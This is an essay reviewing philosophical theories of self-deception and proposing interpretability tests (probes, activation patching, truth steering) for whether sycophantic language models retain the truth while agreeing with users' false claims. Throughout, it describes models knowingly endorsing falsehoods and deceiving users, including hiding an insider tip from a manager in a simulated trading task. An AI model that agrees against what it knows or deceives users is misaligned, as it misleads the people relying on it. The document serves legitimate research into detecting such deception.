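# Does a sycophantic model keep track of the truth? Internal evidence for intentional and merely motivated self-deception

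## Two accounts of self-deception and why sycophantic answers test them

Self-deception is acquiring or keeping a false belief, against the evidence, because of a wish, a fear or some other motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Allison, a mother who believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties although most of the evidence she has points the other way. Allison wants her daughter to be doing well, or dreads the alternative, and this affects how she reads the evidence. Some philosophers think that Allison also believes, at some level, that her daughter is struggling, and some think that she brought herself to believe otherwise on purpose. Others think that neither need be true.

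A similar puzzle arises with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers Canberra. In a fresh conversation, another user asks the same question but adds that he is pretty sure it's Sydney, and the model agrees. The model plainly could have answered correctly. Perhaps its computation no longer included the right answer once the user mentioned Sydney, or perhaps the right answer was there throughout and even helped produce the wrong one. To investigate, researchers can record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, repeat the question without the user's remark, and alter the computation midway to see whether the answer changes. They can't look inside Allison's head for her knowledge of her daughter's difficulties, or rerun her week without the wish.

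The two sides of the philosophical dispute describe different patterns to look for. On the intentionalist account, self-deceivers intentionally get themselves to believe something that they know or suspect is false, or that goes against the evidence. On the deflationary account, motivated bias in handling evidence produces the false belief, and self-deceivers need not intend to deceive themselves or believe the truth.

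### Lying to oneself

Intentionalists model self-deception on deception between two people, in which one person knows that a claim is false and gets the other to believe it. If a single person plays both parts, she must believe both the truth (as deceiver) and the falsehood (as victim). Philosophers call this the dual-belief requirement. She must also intentionally get herself to believe the falsehood. The comparison is useful because it separates self-deception from an honest mistake and explains why people hold self-deceivers responsible for what they end up believing.

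It also makes self-deception look impossible. The dual-belief requirement leads to the static paradox, because it seems that nobody can consciously believe both that her daughter is struggling and that she is not. The requirement of intention leads to the dynamic paradox, because a trick works only on someone who does not see through it, and a person who sets out to fool herself knows what she is doing. A minority of philosophers have concluded that the concept of self-deception is incoherent. Most have tried to resolve the paradoxes, partly because self-deception seems so common.

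Jean-Paul Sartre's discussion of bad faith, his name for lying to oneself, gives a reason to keep the requirement that the self-deceiver know the truth, even though dropping it would be one way out of the problem. According to lecture slides from UC Davis that explain his reasoning, an ordinary liar relies on the other person being unable to see into his mind. I can't hide my mind from myself in that way, yet to lie to myself I must know the truth I am trying to conceal. The philosopher Risto Hilpinen treats Sartre's problem as a special case of the more general question of whether a person can hold jointly inconsistent beliefs.

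Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a collection that reprints his 1986 essay on self-deception, turned the point about knowledge into a claim about causes. His example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has said discouraging things. Carlos knows the examiner and trusts his own charm, but he is aware that the evidence as a whole points to a third failure. This thought is painful, which gives him a motive to make himself believe that he will pass. He acts on it by pushing the bad evidence into the background and dwelling on the good. His awareness that he will probably fail starts this effort, since without it he would have nothing to escape from, and also keeps it going. Reality and memory continue to threaten the pleasant belief, so Carlos has to remember why he needed it.

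Davidson escapes the static paradox by denying that someone who believes each of two contradictory claims must believe them jointly. A man may believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not, as long as he never puts the two together. This requires a boundary in the mind between the two beliefs. Davidson also allows the beliefs to fall short of certainty. Carlos need only think failure more likely than not, or recognise that his evidence makes it so. Other intentionalists have divided the mind more sharply. David Pears gave the deceiving part its own centre of agency, and Amélie Rorty made it a fairly independent agent with its own beliefs and desires. But many intentionalists now want to avoid divisions of the mind that aren't needed to explain ordinary behaviour.

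### Biased belief without a plan

The philosopher Alfred Mele has worked out the deflationary account in the most detail. *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) starts from an ordinary sense of "deceive" that means only causing someone to believe something false. Mele had sincerely but wrongly told his son that a set of keys was on the desk, and had deceived him in that sense. If deceiving another person requires neither knowing the truth nor intending to hide it, deceiving oneself may not require either.

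A wish can lead to a false belief by affecting how a person interprets evidence or which evidence they attend to. A scholar who hopes that a journal was wrong to reject his paper reads the referees' sound objections as misunderstandings. Sid, who is in love with his classmate Roz, interprets her refusals as playing hard to get. Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died, lingers over photographs that show her happy with him because they comfort her, and avoids memories of the times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that she was his favourite. Beth's case is the most instructive because she intentionally chooses where to look but does not intend to deceive herself.

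Mele uses such cases against Davidson's claim that people must see the evidence as unfavourable before they have any reason to distort it. Many biases have no motive. People remember vivid information better than dull information, and when they test a hypothesis they look harder for confirming instances than for disconfirming ones. A wish can trigger these biases by making welcome evidence more vivid or by determining which hypothesis a person tests, and this can happen without her ever noticing that her evidence is, on balance, against her.

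Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, also draws on a psychological theory of when this happens, which holds that people demand stronger evidence for a belief when being wrong about it would be worse for them. Many husbands would find it worse to wrongly conclude that their wife is having an affair than to wrongly trust her, so they demand strong evidence of an affair. An insecure, jealous husband may dread wrongly trusting her more, and so come to believe in an affair on thin evidence even though he very much wants her to be faithful. Neither husband needs a strategy, or any belief about how his way of weighing evidence protects him.

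The same article lists conditions that together are enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief. In plain words:

1. The belief is false.
2. Some motive biases the way the person handles evidence that bears on it, or seems to.
3. That biased handling causes the belief, and does so in a normal way, without a freak chain of events.
4. The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief more strongly.
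5. The person consciously believes that there is a significant chance that the opposite is true.
6. The person reaches the belief by reflective, critical reasoning, and is wrong to think that this reasoning is properly directed.

The 1997 version had only the first four conditions. Mele considers the conditions on the list jointly sufficient for self-deception, but he does not think every one is necessary. For example, a campaign worker who hopes that her candidate is not sexist may search so selectively that the evidence she finds favours him, and Mele still counts her as self-deceived. He added the requirement of reflective reasoning to exclude cases like that of a hungry cat that hears a noise, takes it for food falling into a bowl and comes running. Motivation may well have biased what the cat heard, but few people would call the cat self-deceived.

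The condition about a significant chance responds to a more serious complaint, that Mele's account gives self-deceivers too little inner tension. Robert Audi, in a commentary printed with Mele's 1997 article, argued that a self-deceiver sincerely professes the falsehood while knowing the truth at some level, and that this tension justifies the comparison with deceiving another person. Kent Bach wrote in the same set of commentaries that in self-deception the truth is "dangerously close at hand" and that the person must repeatedly suppress it. Mele answers that suspicion is enough to explain the tension. His 1998 entry *Self-deception* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Edna, who believes that her husband is faithful but has grown cool towards him and keeps asking where he has been. She may simply think there is a fair chance she is wrong. The deflationary account is therefore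 compatible with some sensitivity to the truth, short of belief, and any test of the account has to allow for that.

José Luis Bermúdez raised a different difficulty, now called the selectivity problem. People strongly want many things to be true without becoming biased about them, so a wish alone cannot explain why they become biased in some cases and not others. Bermúdez thinks the difference is an intention to acquire the belief. Mele replies that intentions need explaining too. Suppose a scholar intends to fool himself about his rejected paper, but had no such intention when he was wondering whether the paper was ready to submit. Whatever explains that difference (a strong desire not to send off an unfinished paper, say) might account for the bias directly. This reply seems to remove the intentionalist's advantage, but it doesn't show that intentions are never involved.

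*A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, a 2025 article, objects to Mele's use of the word "deceive". Someone who sincerely but wrongly tells a friend that Sydney is the capital of Australia misleads the friend by mistake, and a mistake is not deception. Sid misleads himself in the same way, since he believes his reading of Roz is correct. The article instead defines deception by function, so that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it. Self-deception would then still be a real kind of deception.

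### Four positions, not two

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two requirements of the traditional model as separable, and philosophers have taken up all four combinations of accepting or rejecting each one. Conflating the requirements would leave only two options, a schemer who knows the truth or an innocent who has never grasped it.

For Roy Sorensen and Bermúdez, self-deception is intentional, but the self-deceiver need not keep believing the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who destroys the records of her illegal dealings and forges diary entries to cover them up, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators arrive a year later, she consults the forged evidence and sincerely believes that she was not involved. She deceived herself intentionally without ever holding both beliefs at once. In his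 commentary on Mele, Bermúdez adds that the self-deceiver may intend only to come to believe something, whether or not it is true, and so need not have believed it false even at the start.

Not everyone accepts such cases as genuine self-deception. Davidson imagined writing the wrong date for an unpleasant meeting in his appointment book and counting on his bad memory to make him believe it later. He denied that this was a pure case of self-deception, because once he forgets his intention, it no longer sustains the belief. Mele grants that people can deceive themselves this way but finds it far from what ordinary self-deceivers do.

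The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the reverse combination, the true belief without the intention, to Bach and to Mark Johnston. On this view, Allison believes that her daughter is struggling. That belief, together with her wish that it were not so, moves her to avoid the thought and to believe the opposite, without any plan to deceive herself. Johnston is the safer example, because Bach fits this description poorly. In his commentary, Bach agreed with Mele that a self-deceiver need not believe the unwelcome truth, and Davidson had already read Bach's earlier work as denying that the self-deceiver can really believe in the weight of the contrary evidence. Bach does insist that the unwelcome thought keeps threatening to come to mind.

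Mele and Annette Barnes drop both requirements. In their view, Allison may never have believed that her daughter has difficulties, since uncertainty or suspicion can be enough to motivate the bias.

| | The self-deceiver still believes the truth | The self-deceiver need not believe the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention required** | Davidson: Carlos knows that he will probably fail, and works to believe that he will pass | Sorensen, Bermúdez: the official forges her diary and forgets |
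| **No intention required** | Johnston (and Bach, on one reading): Allison believes that her daughter is struggling and is moved to avoid the thought | Mele, Barnes: Allison misreads the evidence and never reaches the true belief |

So showing that a self-deceiver still knew the truth would place her in the left-hand column but leave open whether she deceived herself intentionally. Even showing that this knowledge helped cause her false belief would not quite settle the question, because that is true of both Carlos and Johnston's Allison, who differ only in that Allison has no intention to deceive herself.

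### Sycophantic answers

In research on language models, sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. This can include praising bad poems and business plans, but here a sycophantic answer is one that endorses a user's false claim although the model answers correctly when the claim is absent. In the example, "Sydney" is sycophantic only because the model answers "Canberra" when nobody has mentioned Sydney. A model that answers "Sydney" both times is ignorant, like the friend who has the capital wrong. Pressure means anything added to the prompt that favours a false answer, such as the user's stated opinion, an expression of doubt about a correct reply, or a report that everybody else chose Sydney.

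Training is one likely source of the habit. Developers commonly adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right. This gives the model a persistent tendency to agree, which we can compare to Allison's wish without assuming that the model wants anything.

The comparison is loose in other ways too. A user's claim is weak evidence, so a model that gives it some weight may be responding reasonably. A more serious difference is that Allison believes her daughter is fine, whereas a model might output "Sydney" just to agree with the user, with nothing in its later processing that treats Sydney as the capital. That would be closer to deceiving the user than to self-deception. These differences are reasons to test the model in several ways.

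### Looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer performs the same general kind of calculation with its own weights, which are settings fixed by training. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. When the question stands alone, "Canberra" should be much more probable than the alternatives. The numbers a model computes for a particular prompt are its activations. Unlike the weights, they differ from prompt to prompt.

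The residual stream is the list of numbers at each token's position that the model updates layer by layer. Each layer reads the list, computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. Information from an early layer can therefore last until the end unless something later cancels or overwrites it, so it makes sense to ask whether the stream still encodes the true answer when the model gives a false one. For example, numbers that encode Canberra could remain in the stream while other additions shift the output towards Sydney.

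Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads, and each head assigns a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Without attention heads, the word "Sydney" in the user's remark could not affect an answer that begins several tokens later. Layers also contain feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately and seem to supply much of a model's recall of facts.

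A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers might run the model on thousands of statements labelled true or false, record the activations at one layer, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. They then test the rule on new statements. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model contains a truth signal if someone can read off the correct answer, or the falsity of a claim, from its activations. The term does not imply that the model believes anything. Truth retention means that the truth signal is still present while the model gives the false answer.

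Activation patching lets researchers test whether activations affect the answer, rather than only read them. Researchers run the model on the plain question, which yields "Canberra", and again with the user's remark, which yields "Sydney". They then repeat the run with the remark, but replace the activations at a chosen layer and position with those from the plain run. If the answer flips back to "Canberra", the activations at that point affect the answer. But the patch replaces everything stored there, including any information about the user's opinion, so a flip does not by itself isolate the effect of the truth signal. Truth steering is the claim that this signal helps cause the false answer, much as Carlos's awareness that he will fail helps cause his belief that he will pass. To show truth steering, researchers have to change the truth signal, change as little else as possible, and see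 whether the model still answers "Sydney".

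## What each account predicts inside a model

When a user says he is pretty sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney and a model agrees, several processes could have produced the answer, and only some resemble self-deception. In the list below, words such as "lie" and "intend" refer to patterns in how the model computes its answer, without implying that it has a mind.

- Ignorance: the model never had a reliable answer, and if it outputs "Canberra" it does so by luck.
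- Ordinary updating: the model treats the user's remark as evidence and comes to favour Sydney, as a person might after talking to a confident stranger.
- Lying to the user: the model goes on treating Canberra as the capital in its own processing and outputs "Sydney" anyway.
- Intentional self-deception with the truth retained: the model uses the information that Canberra is the capital to bring itself to treat Sydney as the capital, and that information stays encoded throughout. This is the pattern of Davidson's Carlos.
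- Intentional self-deception with the truth lost on the way: the true answer starts the same process but has gone by the time the model outputs "Sydney". The human version is the official who forges her diary and forgets.
- Motivated bias with the truth retained: a trained tendency to agree leads the model to treat Sydney as the capital, without any plan, while Canberra remains encoded. Johnston describes Allison this way.
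- Motivated bias with the truth lost: the same tendency skews the processing so that the model drops Canberra or never arrives at it, as in Mele's account.

### Five tests

The baseline test is to ask the question without the user's remark and check that the model answers correctly. One reply is not enough, because chatbots usually draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a model that ranks "Canberra" first may sometimes output "Sydney" without any pressure from the user. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) therefore compares the probabilities of the true and false answers before a token is drawn. Asking the model afterwards whether it knew the answer doesn't help, because the new question changes the activations and the reply reflects the changed state. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE".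 Every run was in the same state at that point, so the models could not have stored different choices, yet they later reported different ones.

The motive test checks whether the error depends on a motive to agree, by holding the evidence fixed and varying the motive. Ziva Kunda did this with people in a 1987 study that Mele describes. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article warning that caffeine causes a breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who were not at risk, the difference was much smaller and slightly reversed. When Kunda made the reported danger milder, the women who consumed a lot were no less convinced than the others.

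For a model, researchers could attribute the claim about Sydney to the user's brother, who knows as much geography as the user, and say that the user has no opinion. The model then has about the same evidence but no user opinion to agree with. If it now answers "Canberra", its earlier error probably came from a motive to agree. *Telling FIBS* (2026) combines the baseline and motive tests in one criterion for a knowing falsehood. The prompt must contain a pressure or incentive that we would expect the model to give in to, given its training, and the model must state the truth with high probability once researchers remove that pressure and change as little else as possible.

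Passing the motive test would show that a model's self-deception is motivated, but not that it is intentional. The philosopher William Talbott suggested that self-deceivers want to believe a claim whether or not it is true, whereas other people would rather not believe it if it is false. A model that training has pushed to agree with users whether or not they are right resembles these self-deceivers. But Mele replies to Talbott, much as he does to Bermúdez, that the preference could explain the bias directly, without an intention.

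To test whether the model retains the truth, researchers apply a probe to its activations while it produces "Sydney". They need to check several layers and token positions, because a signal that is clear just after the model reads the question may fade before the last layer. They also need to compare the signal's strength with that in the plain run, since a deflationary self-deceiver may still suspect the truth.

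In truth steering, researchers leave the user's remark in place, weaken or strengthen the truth signal, and check whether "Sydney" becomes more or less probable.

The acceptance test checks whether the model relies on the falsehood in later reasoning. Researchers can ask which state or territory contains the capital. A model that has accepted Sydney as the capital should answer New South Wales, while one that still relies on Canberra should answer the Australian Capital Territory. But a lying model might also answer New South Wales to stay consistent, so researchers have to ask the question where the model gains nothing by agreeing, for instance in a note for a colleague who has expressed no opinion.

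| State | Correct without pressure | Error depends on a motive to agree | Truth retention | Truth steering | Relies on the falsehood later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Ordinary updating | Yes | No | No, or weakened | No | Yes |
| Lying to the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the aim is to mislead | No |
| Intentional self-deception, truth retained | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
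| Intentional self-deception, truth lost | Yes | Yes | Early, then gone | Early only | Yes |
| Motivated bias, truth retained | Yes | Yes | Yes | On Johnston's view | Yes |
| Motivated bias, truth lost | Yes | Yes | No, or only a trace | No | Yes |

### The Canberra example, row by row

An ignorant model fails the baseline test. Asked the question without the user's remark, it might spread its probability over Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. Adding the remark shifts the model towards Sydney because it has no stronger evidence about the answer. The model contains no truth signal for a probe to find.

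A model that updates in the ordinary way answers "Canberra" to the plain question. When the remark arrives, its truth signal should move towards Sydney, and so should its follow-up answers. A geography teacher's remark should shift it further than a small child's, and how much either of them would mind being corrected should make no difference. This is realistic, because prompts can change what a model treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that taking on a persona with a historically different worldview shifted models' internal truth representations, but only part of the way. A partial shift from Canberra towards Sydney would fit ordinary updating about as well as Mele's kind of bias, so the motive test is needed to tell them apart.

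A model can have a truth signal and give a false answer without lying. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, sets out conditions for strategic deception by a model. In the example, the model must represent "Sydney" as false, have a state that works like a desire for the user to believe it, and represent its answer as a way of bringing that about, and these states must together cause the answer. Thormann points out that sycophancy may not meet these conditions. If training simply penalised contradicting users, the model may agree by reflex, much as a frightened opossum plays dead without trying to make the predator believe anything.

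Such a reflex would give the same results as lying on most of the tests, since the model would still encode Canberra and not accept Sydney. To tell them apart, researchers can vary what the listener already knows. Shkolnikov did this in a simulated stock-trading task, where models leaned more towards hiding an insider tip from a manager who had not heard about it. Suppose the user in the Canberra example mentions that he has an atlas open at the right page. "Sydney" can no longer mislead him, so a model that aims to mislead would have no reason to say it, while a model with a reflex to agree might well still do so.

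The same difference explains the qualified entry under truth steering. A model that aims to keep the user from learning the capital has to use the truth to identify which answer to withhold, whereas one that aims only to agree can repeat "Sydney" without using the truth.

Carlos's pattern predicts a plain yes in every column. The model encodes Canberra as the capital, this information helps push it towards answering Sydney, and it then places the capital in New South Wales. Davidson's boundary between contradictory beliefs suggests that a probe could still read "Canberra" while the model worked out its follow-up answers, but that this information would not correct them.

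The timing of the tests matters when the truth disappears during self-deception. Lynch (2009), in *Prospects for an Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, offers intentionalists an explanation of how this could happen. He grants for the sake of argument that people who do something intentionally know that they are doing it. A person who intentionally lies to herself or distorts the evidence therefore knows that she has done so and won't be taken in. Controlling one's attention may work better. Lynch imagines Harry, a goalkeeper who has been letting in easy shots. Harry avoids thinking about them and concentrates on his few good performances, until he forgets the bad ones and believes that he is a good goalkeeper. He can aim at this result without knowing when he has reached it, just as people intentionally do things to fall asleep without knowing when they succeed. The strategy may remove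 the knowledge that would have spoiled it, although Lynch notes that people find it hard to suppress unwanted thoughts.

A model that followed Harry's pattern would encode Canberra in its earlier layers, and weakening that signal there would make "Sydney" less probable. The signal would be gone by the last layers, so researchers who looked only at those layers would mistake this pattern for Mele's kind of bias.

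Johnston's Allison looks like Carlos on all five tests. But motivated bias could also produce truth retention without truth steering. The tendency to agree might push both the output and later processing towards Sydney, while Canberra stayed in the residual stream without affecting either.

If Mele's deflationary account fits the model, the truth signal fades or never forms. The word "Sydney" might draw the attention heads away from whatever would have triggered recall of Canberra. A faint signal for Canberra could survive, like Edna's suspicion about her husband, and still be consistent with Mele's account.

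### What truth retention leaves open

If a probe found Canberra encoded as clearly under pressure as in the plain run, that would count against ignorance, ordinary updating and Mele's kind of bias. It would fit lying to the user, Carlos's pattern and Johnston's, so showing that the model retains the truth is not enough to show that it intends to deceive itself.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses the Sydney example to contrast two explanations of sycophancy. In "blind agreement", the model does not distinguish correct from incorrect beliefs. In "registered-but-overridden", it detects the error and agrees anyway. Evidence for the second explanation would still fit every account in which the model retains the truth, including one in which it agrees by mere reflex. Pandey calls this second pattern "lying" only in a mechanistic sense and makes no claim about intent.

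Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some denied that a voice was their own but showed bodily reactions, such as changes in the skin's electrical response, that normally go with recognising it. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people believed both that the voice was theirs and that it was not. Mele objects that it may take less for the body to react to a person's own voice than for the person to believe, even unconsciously, that the voice is theirs. The same objection applies to a reading from a probe. Even if the reaction did reveal a belief, we would still need evidence that the person intended to mislead herself.

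Truth retention also doesn't settle whether the model is deceiving itself or the user. Suppose the model agrees with a user that Sydney is Australia's capital, then books him a flight to Canberra when he wants to tour the national parliament. The model has told him something false, but its own planning is still correct, so it has deceived him and not itself.

Some philosophers would deny that self-deceivers must accept the falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but avoids looking at her test results and hurries away when her teacher wants to discuss them. Audi thinks that a self-deceiver like Ellen sincerely avows the falsehood without believing it, and Tamar Gendler thinks that a kind of pretence replaces belief. Critics answer that people who merely say or pretend something hardly seem deceived. Even on Audi's and Gendler's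 views, the model that books the flight to Canberra is a weak candidate for self-deception, since "Sydney" guides only its one reply.

### Taking the truth away

Truth steering is the most discriminating of the five tests because the possible explanations predict different results, two of them opposite. The test varies the strength of the truth signal while holding the user's remark fixed. If the model uses the truth in order to avoid it, strengthening the signal should make a false answer more likely. If the signal has no influence, changing its strength should make no difference. If the signal counteracts the pressure to agree, strengthening it should make a false answer less likely.

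Truth steering implies, oddly, that a model could become more accurate by losing information. Suppose a user says that his team lost a quiz point on the capital of Australia and that he is sure the official answer is a mistake, but does not say what his team answered. The model must choose between Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth. To side with the user, it has to avoid the official answer, which it can do reliably only by using the information that the answer is Canberra. If it avoids Canberra this way in a share *a* of runs and guesses at random in the rest, it will choose Canberra in (1 − *a*)/4 of all runs, or 5 per cent when *a* is 0.8. Without the truth signal, the model can only guess, so its score should rise to about 25 per cent.

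When the user names Sydney, the model can copy the name, so its error is much weaker evidence that it is using the truth. Truth steering still predicts that the model will say "Sydney" less often when researchers remove the signal. Pandey instead found that sycophancy rose after he silenced attention heads that carry a signal that the statement is wrong.

An intentionalist could reply that removing the truth signal takes information away from the model, which makes it reasonable to rely on the user's claim. The extra "Sydney" answers might then come from ordinary updating on that claim, which would hide whatever the truth signal did before its removal. This is a good objection to using removal alone. Researchers can avoid the problem by using questions like the quiz, where the user names no answer to copy, or by strengthening the signal, which takes no information away. If a stronger truth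 signal makes "Sydney" less probable, it is hard to see how the model could be using that signal to reach "Sydney".

The intentionalist could also say that researchers intervened too late, after the model's representation of the truth had already affected its answer, as in Harry's case. If so, intervening in an earlier layer should reduce the false answers. Or researchers may have changed the wrong signal. Davidson allows self-deception to start from the thought that one ought rationally to believe the unwelcome claim. A model might encode which answer the evidence supports separately from which answer is true, and a probe trained on true and false statements might miss the first signal.

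Bermúdez and Talbott go further, because they think a person can intend to acquire a belief without first believing the opposite. A model that fitted their view might never encode Canberra under pressure, and it would give the same results on all five tests as a model with the motivated bias Mele describes. Mele does not claim that such hidden intentions are impossible, but he asks what evidence they would explain better than motivated bias does. None of the five tests could provide that evidence for this version of intentionalism.

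A positive result would not prove the intentionalist right either, since it would fit Johnston's Allison as well as Carlos. Researchers could try to distinguish the two cases by looking for flexibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research, which it calls controversial, suggesting that people can pursue goals unconsciously and adjust their methods as the evidence changes. If researchers blocked a model's usual way of turning away from Canberra and the model found another, that would look more like a plan than a fixed bias.

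The plan might still not be the model's own. Shkolnikov compares a model to a person reading out a misleading script, who may deceive the listener even though someone else devised the strategy. A model's deceptive aim could likewise come from its prompt or training, and Shkolnikov knows of no experiment showing that such an aim originated in the model itself.

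## Ruling out ignorance and ordinary updating

A model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia may never have had a reliable answer, or it may have changed its answer because it took the user's claim as evidence. Neither would be self-deception. Researchers can test for both using only the model's outputs, by changing what they ask and who makes the false claim.

### Did the model know the answer?

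The first step is to ask each question without the user's remark and drop the ones the model gets wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did this by running each question once, with the model always outputting its most probable token. This method still keeps questions on which the model barely prefers the right option, say by 30 per cent to 28 per cent. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, kept a question only if the model gave the correct option a probability above 0.8, which makes it at least four times as probable as any other option.

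A confident answer can be correct by luck, since a model with a habit of picking option B will be right about a quarter of the time on four-option questions. Repeating the question helps to rule out luck if something varies between the runs. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, opened 13 separate conversations with each question before applying any pressure. For each conversation, they used the model's opening answers in the other twelve to judge whether it could solve the question. They classed the question as solvable if at least 80 per cent of those answers were correct and unsolvable if at most 20 per cent were, and excluded cases in between. A model guessing independently among four options would reach the 80 per cent threshold about four times in 100,000.

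Researchers then need to score changes of answer, because agreement alone proves little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that seven small models agreed with a user's false belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average. But they did not remove the questions that the models got wrong anyway, and a model choosing at random among four options would agree 25 per cent of the time without being influenced at all. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, avoid this by defining sycophancy as the change that the stated belief causes. They take the model's raw score for the answer that agrees with the user, subtract its score for the answer that doesn't, and compare this margin in two versions of the prompt:

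Δ = margin with the user's belief − margin without it

If a model would have said "Sydney" anyway, its Δ is about zero. A positive Δ means that the user's belief shifted the model towards the user's answer, though the shift may be too small to change what the model says.

A simpler measure counts how often a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, used it on a task in which six older models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the user then contradicted them. Interpreting the results requires knowing each model's baseline accuracy. Half the reviews were fake, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, and DeepSeek V3 managed 51.5 per cent. Nearly every correct answer it gave up must therefore have been a guess. The flip rates are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy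 figures, because V3's flips away from the truth exceed its flips towards it by 21 percentage points, yet its accuracy fell by only 7. Asking "Are you sure?" and inviting the model to reconsider changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, so some changes occur even when the user makes no rival claim.

### Models yield mostly on claims they can't check

Yang and colleagues tested eight current models from eight developers, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed the same wrong answer three times. The models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about common facts and simple clinical facts. The Canberra question is about a common fact, so a current model will seldom give in on it.

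Logic puzzles gave a different result. Each puzzle came with a list of clues, and the researchers used a program to find the smallest number of clues that together contradict the user's answer, such as "the Dane owns the dog". Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4 per cent of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it and in 48 per cent when 12 or 16 were needed. The easy and hard questions came in pairs that shared a puzzle and its clues, so the difference comes from the question asked.

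The researchers then split the hard puzzles by whether the model could solve them. Models gave in during 11 of 310 conversations about puzzles they could solve (3.5 per cent) and 114 of 321 about puzzles they couldn't (35.5 per cent). More than nine in ten of these concessions came from models that had no reliable answer to give up. The researchers also set two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to maximum reasoning. Both solved nearly all the hard puzzles, and neither adopted a wrong answer in any of 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations.

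This leaves fewer cases in which a model "knows but says otherwise". When a model follows a confident user on a puzzle it can't solve, that counts as ignorance. It can still be sycophancy in the broad sense that the user's claim changed the answer, but the model isn't contradicting anything it knew. These models failed on the same puzzles when nobody had offered an opinion. This weakens the objection, open to a defender of Mele, that the model had evidence for the truth in the prompt's clues and might have failed to work it out because it wanted to agree.

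Some cases do fall into this class, though, and there are many more of them in small models. Kumarappan and Mujoo had a single insistent user contradict four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on humanities questions that each had answered with a probability above 0.8. Llama 3.1 8B yielded on 44 per cent of the questions, Mistral 7B on 65.5, Gemma 2 9B on 51.4 and Qwen 2.5 7B on 7.8. They counted a model as yielding when its activations in a late layer were closer to the usual pattern for a wrong answer than to the pattern for the right one, so these figures may not match the printed replies exactly.

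Llama also yielded more often when it had to work out the answer. It yielded on 34 per cent of biology questions, 65.5 per cent of questions that need calculation, and 78.1 per cent of a small set of 32 computer science questions, all of which it had answered correctly and with confidence. Evidently, a model that gives the right answer a high probability can't always check a claim against it. Tests for self-deception therefore work better with facts that the model can recall directly.

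### The user as one source among several

A model that passes the baseline test may still be updating in the ordinary way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that factual sycophancy is largely this kind of updating, in which models revise their answers in response to information in the prompt and give a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves.

They tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on hard multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. To each question they added one sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. They then varied the source of the claim: the user, a friend of the user with no credentials, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources in agreement, or a lookup tool the model had called. In a separate experiment they described the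 source as right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time.

The models followed false claims from every kind of source. They followed credible outside sources far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often the more accurate the prompt said it was. In another test, the user and an outside source each backed a different wrong answer, and the researchers repeated every prompt with the two answers swapped. When a model changed its answer, it usually sided with the more trustworthy source against the user. If pleasing the user were the main cause of these changes, the models should usually have sided with the user.

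An unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from the friend, which favours a motive as the explanation. This comparison is similar to the motive test with the user's brother.

The researchers next varied who would see the answer. In one condition, the prompt said that the user would read it and could respond. In the other, it said that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the models by a similar amount in both. This could have been because the models ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and gave them a side task in which the best choice depended on who that was. The models identified the recipient correctly and used that information in the side task.

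This result is evidence against the view that the model agrees to win the user's approval or to mislead him, because neither aim gives it a reason to agree in private. It is weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreeing, which could operate whether or not the user is watching, and Mele's jealous husband can deceive himself without an audience too. In both conditions, the model was also told that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have already weakened any tendency to seek approval.

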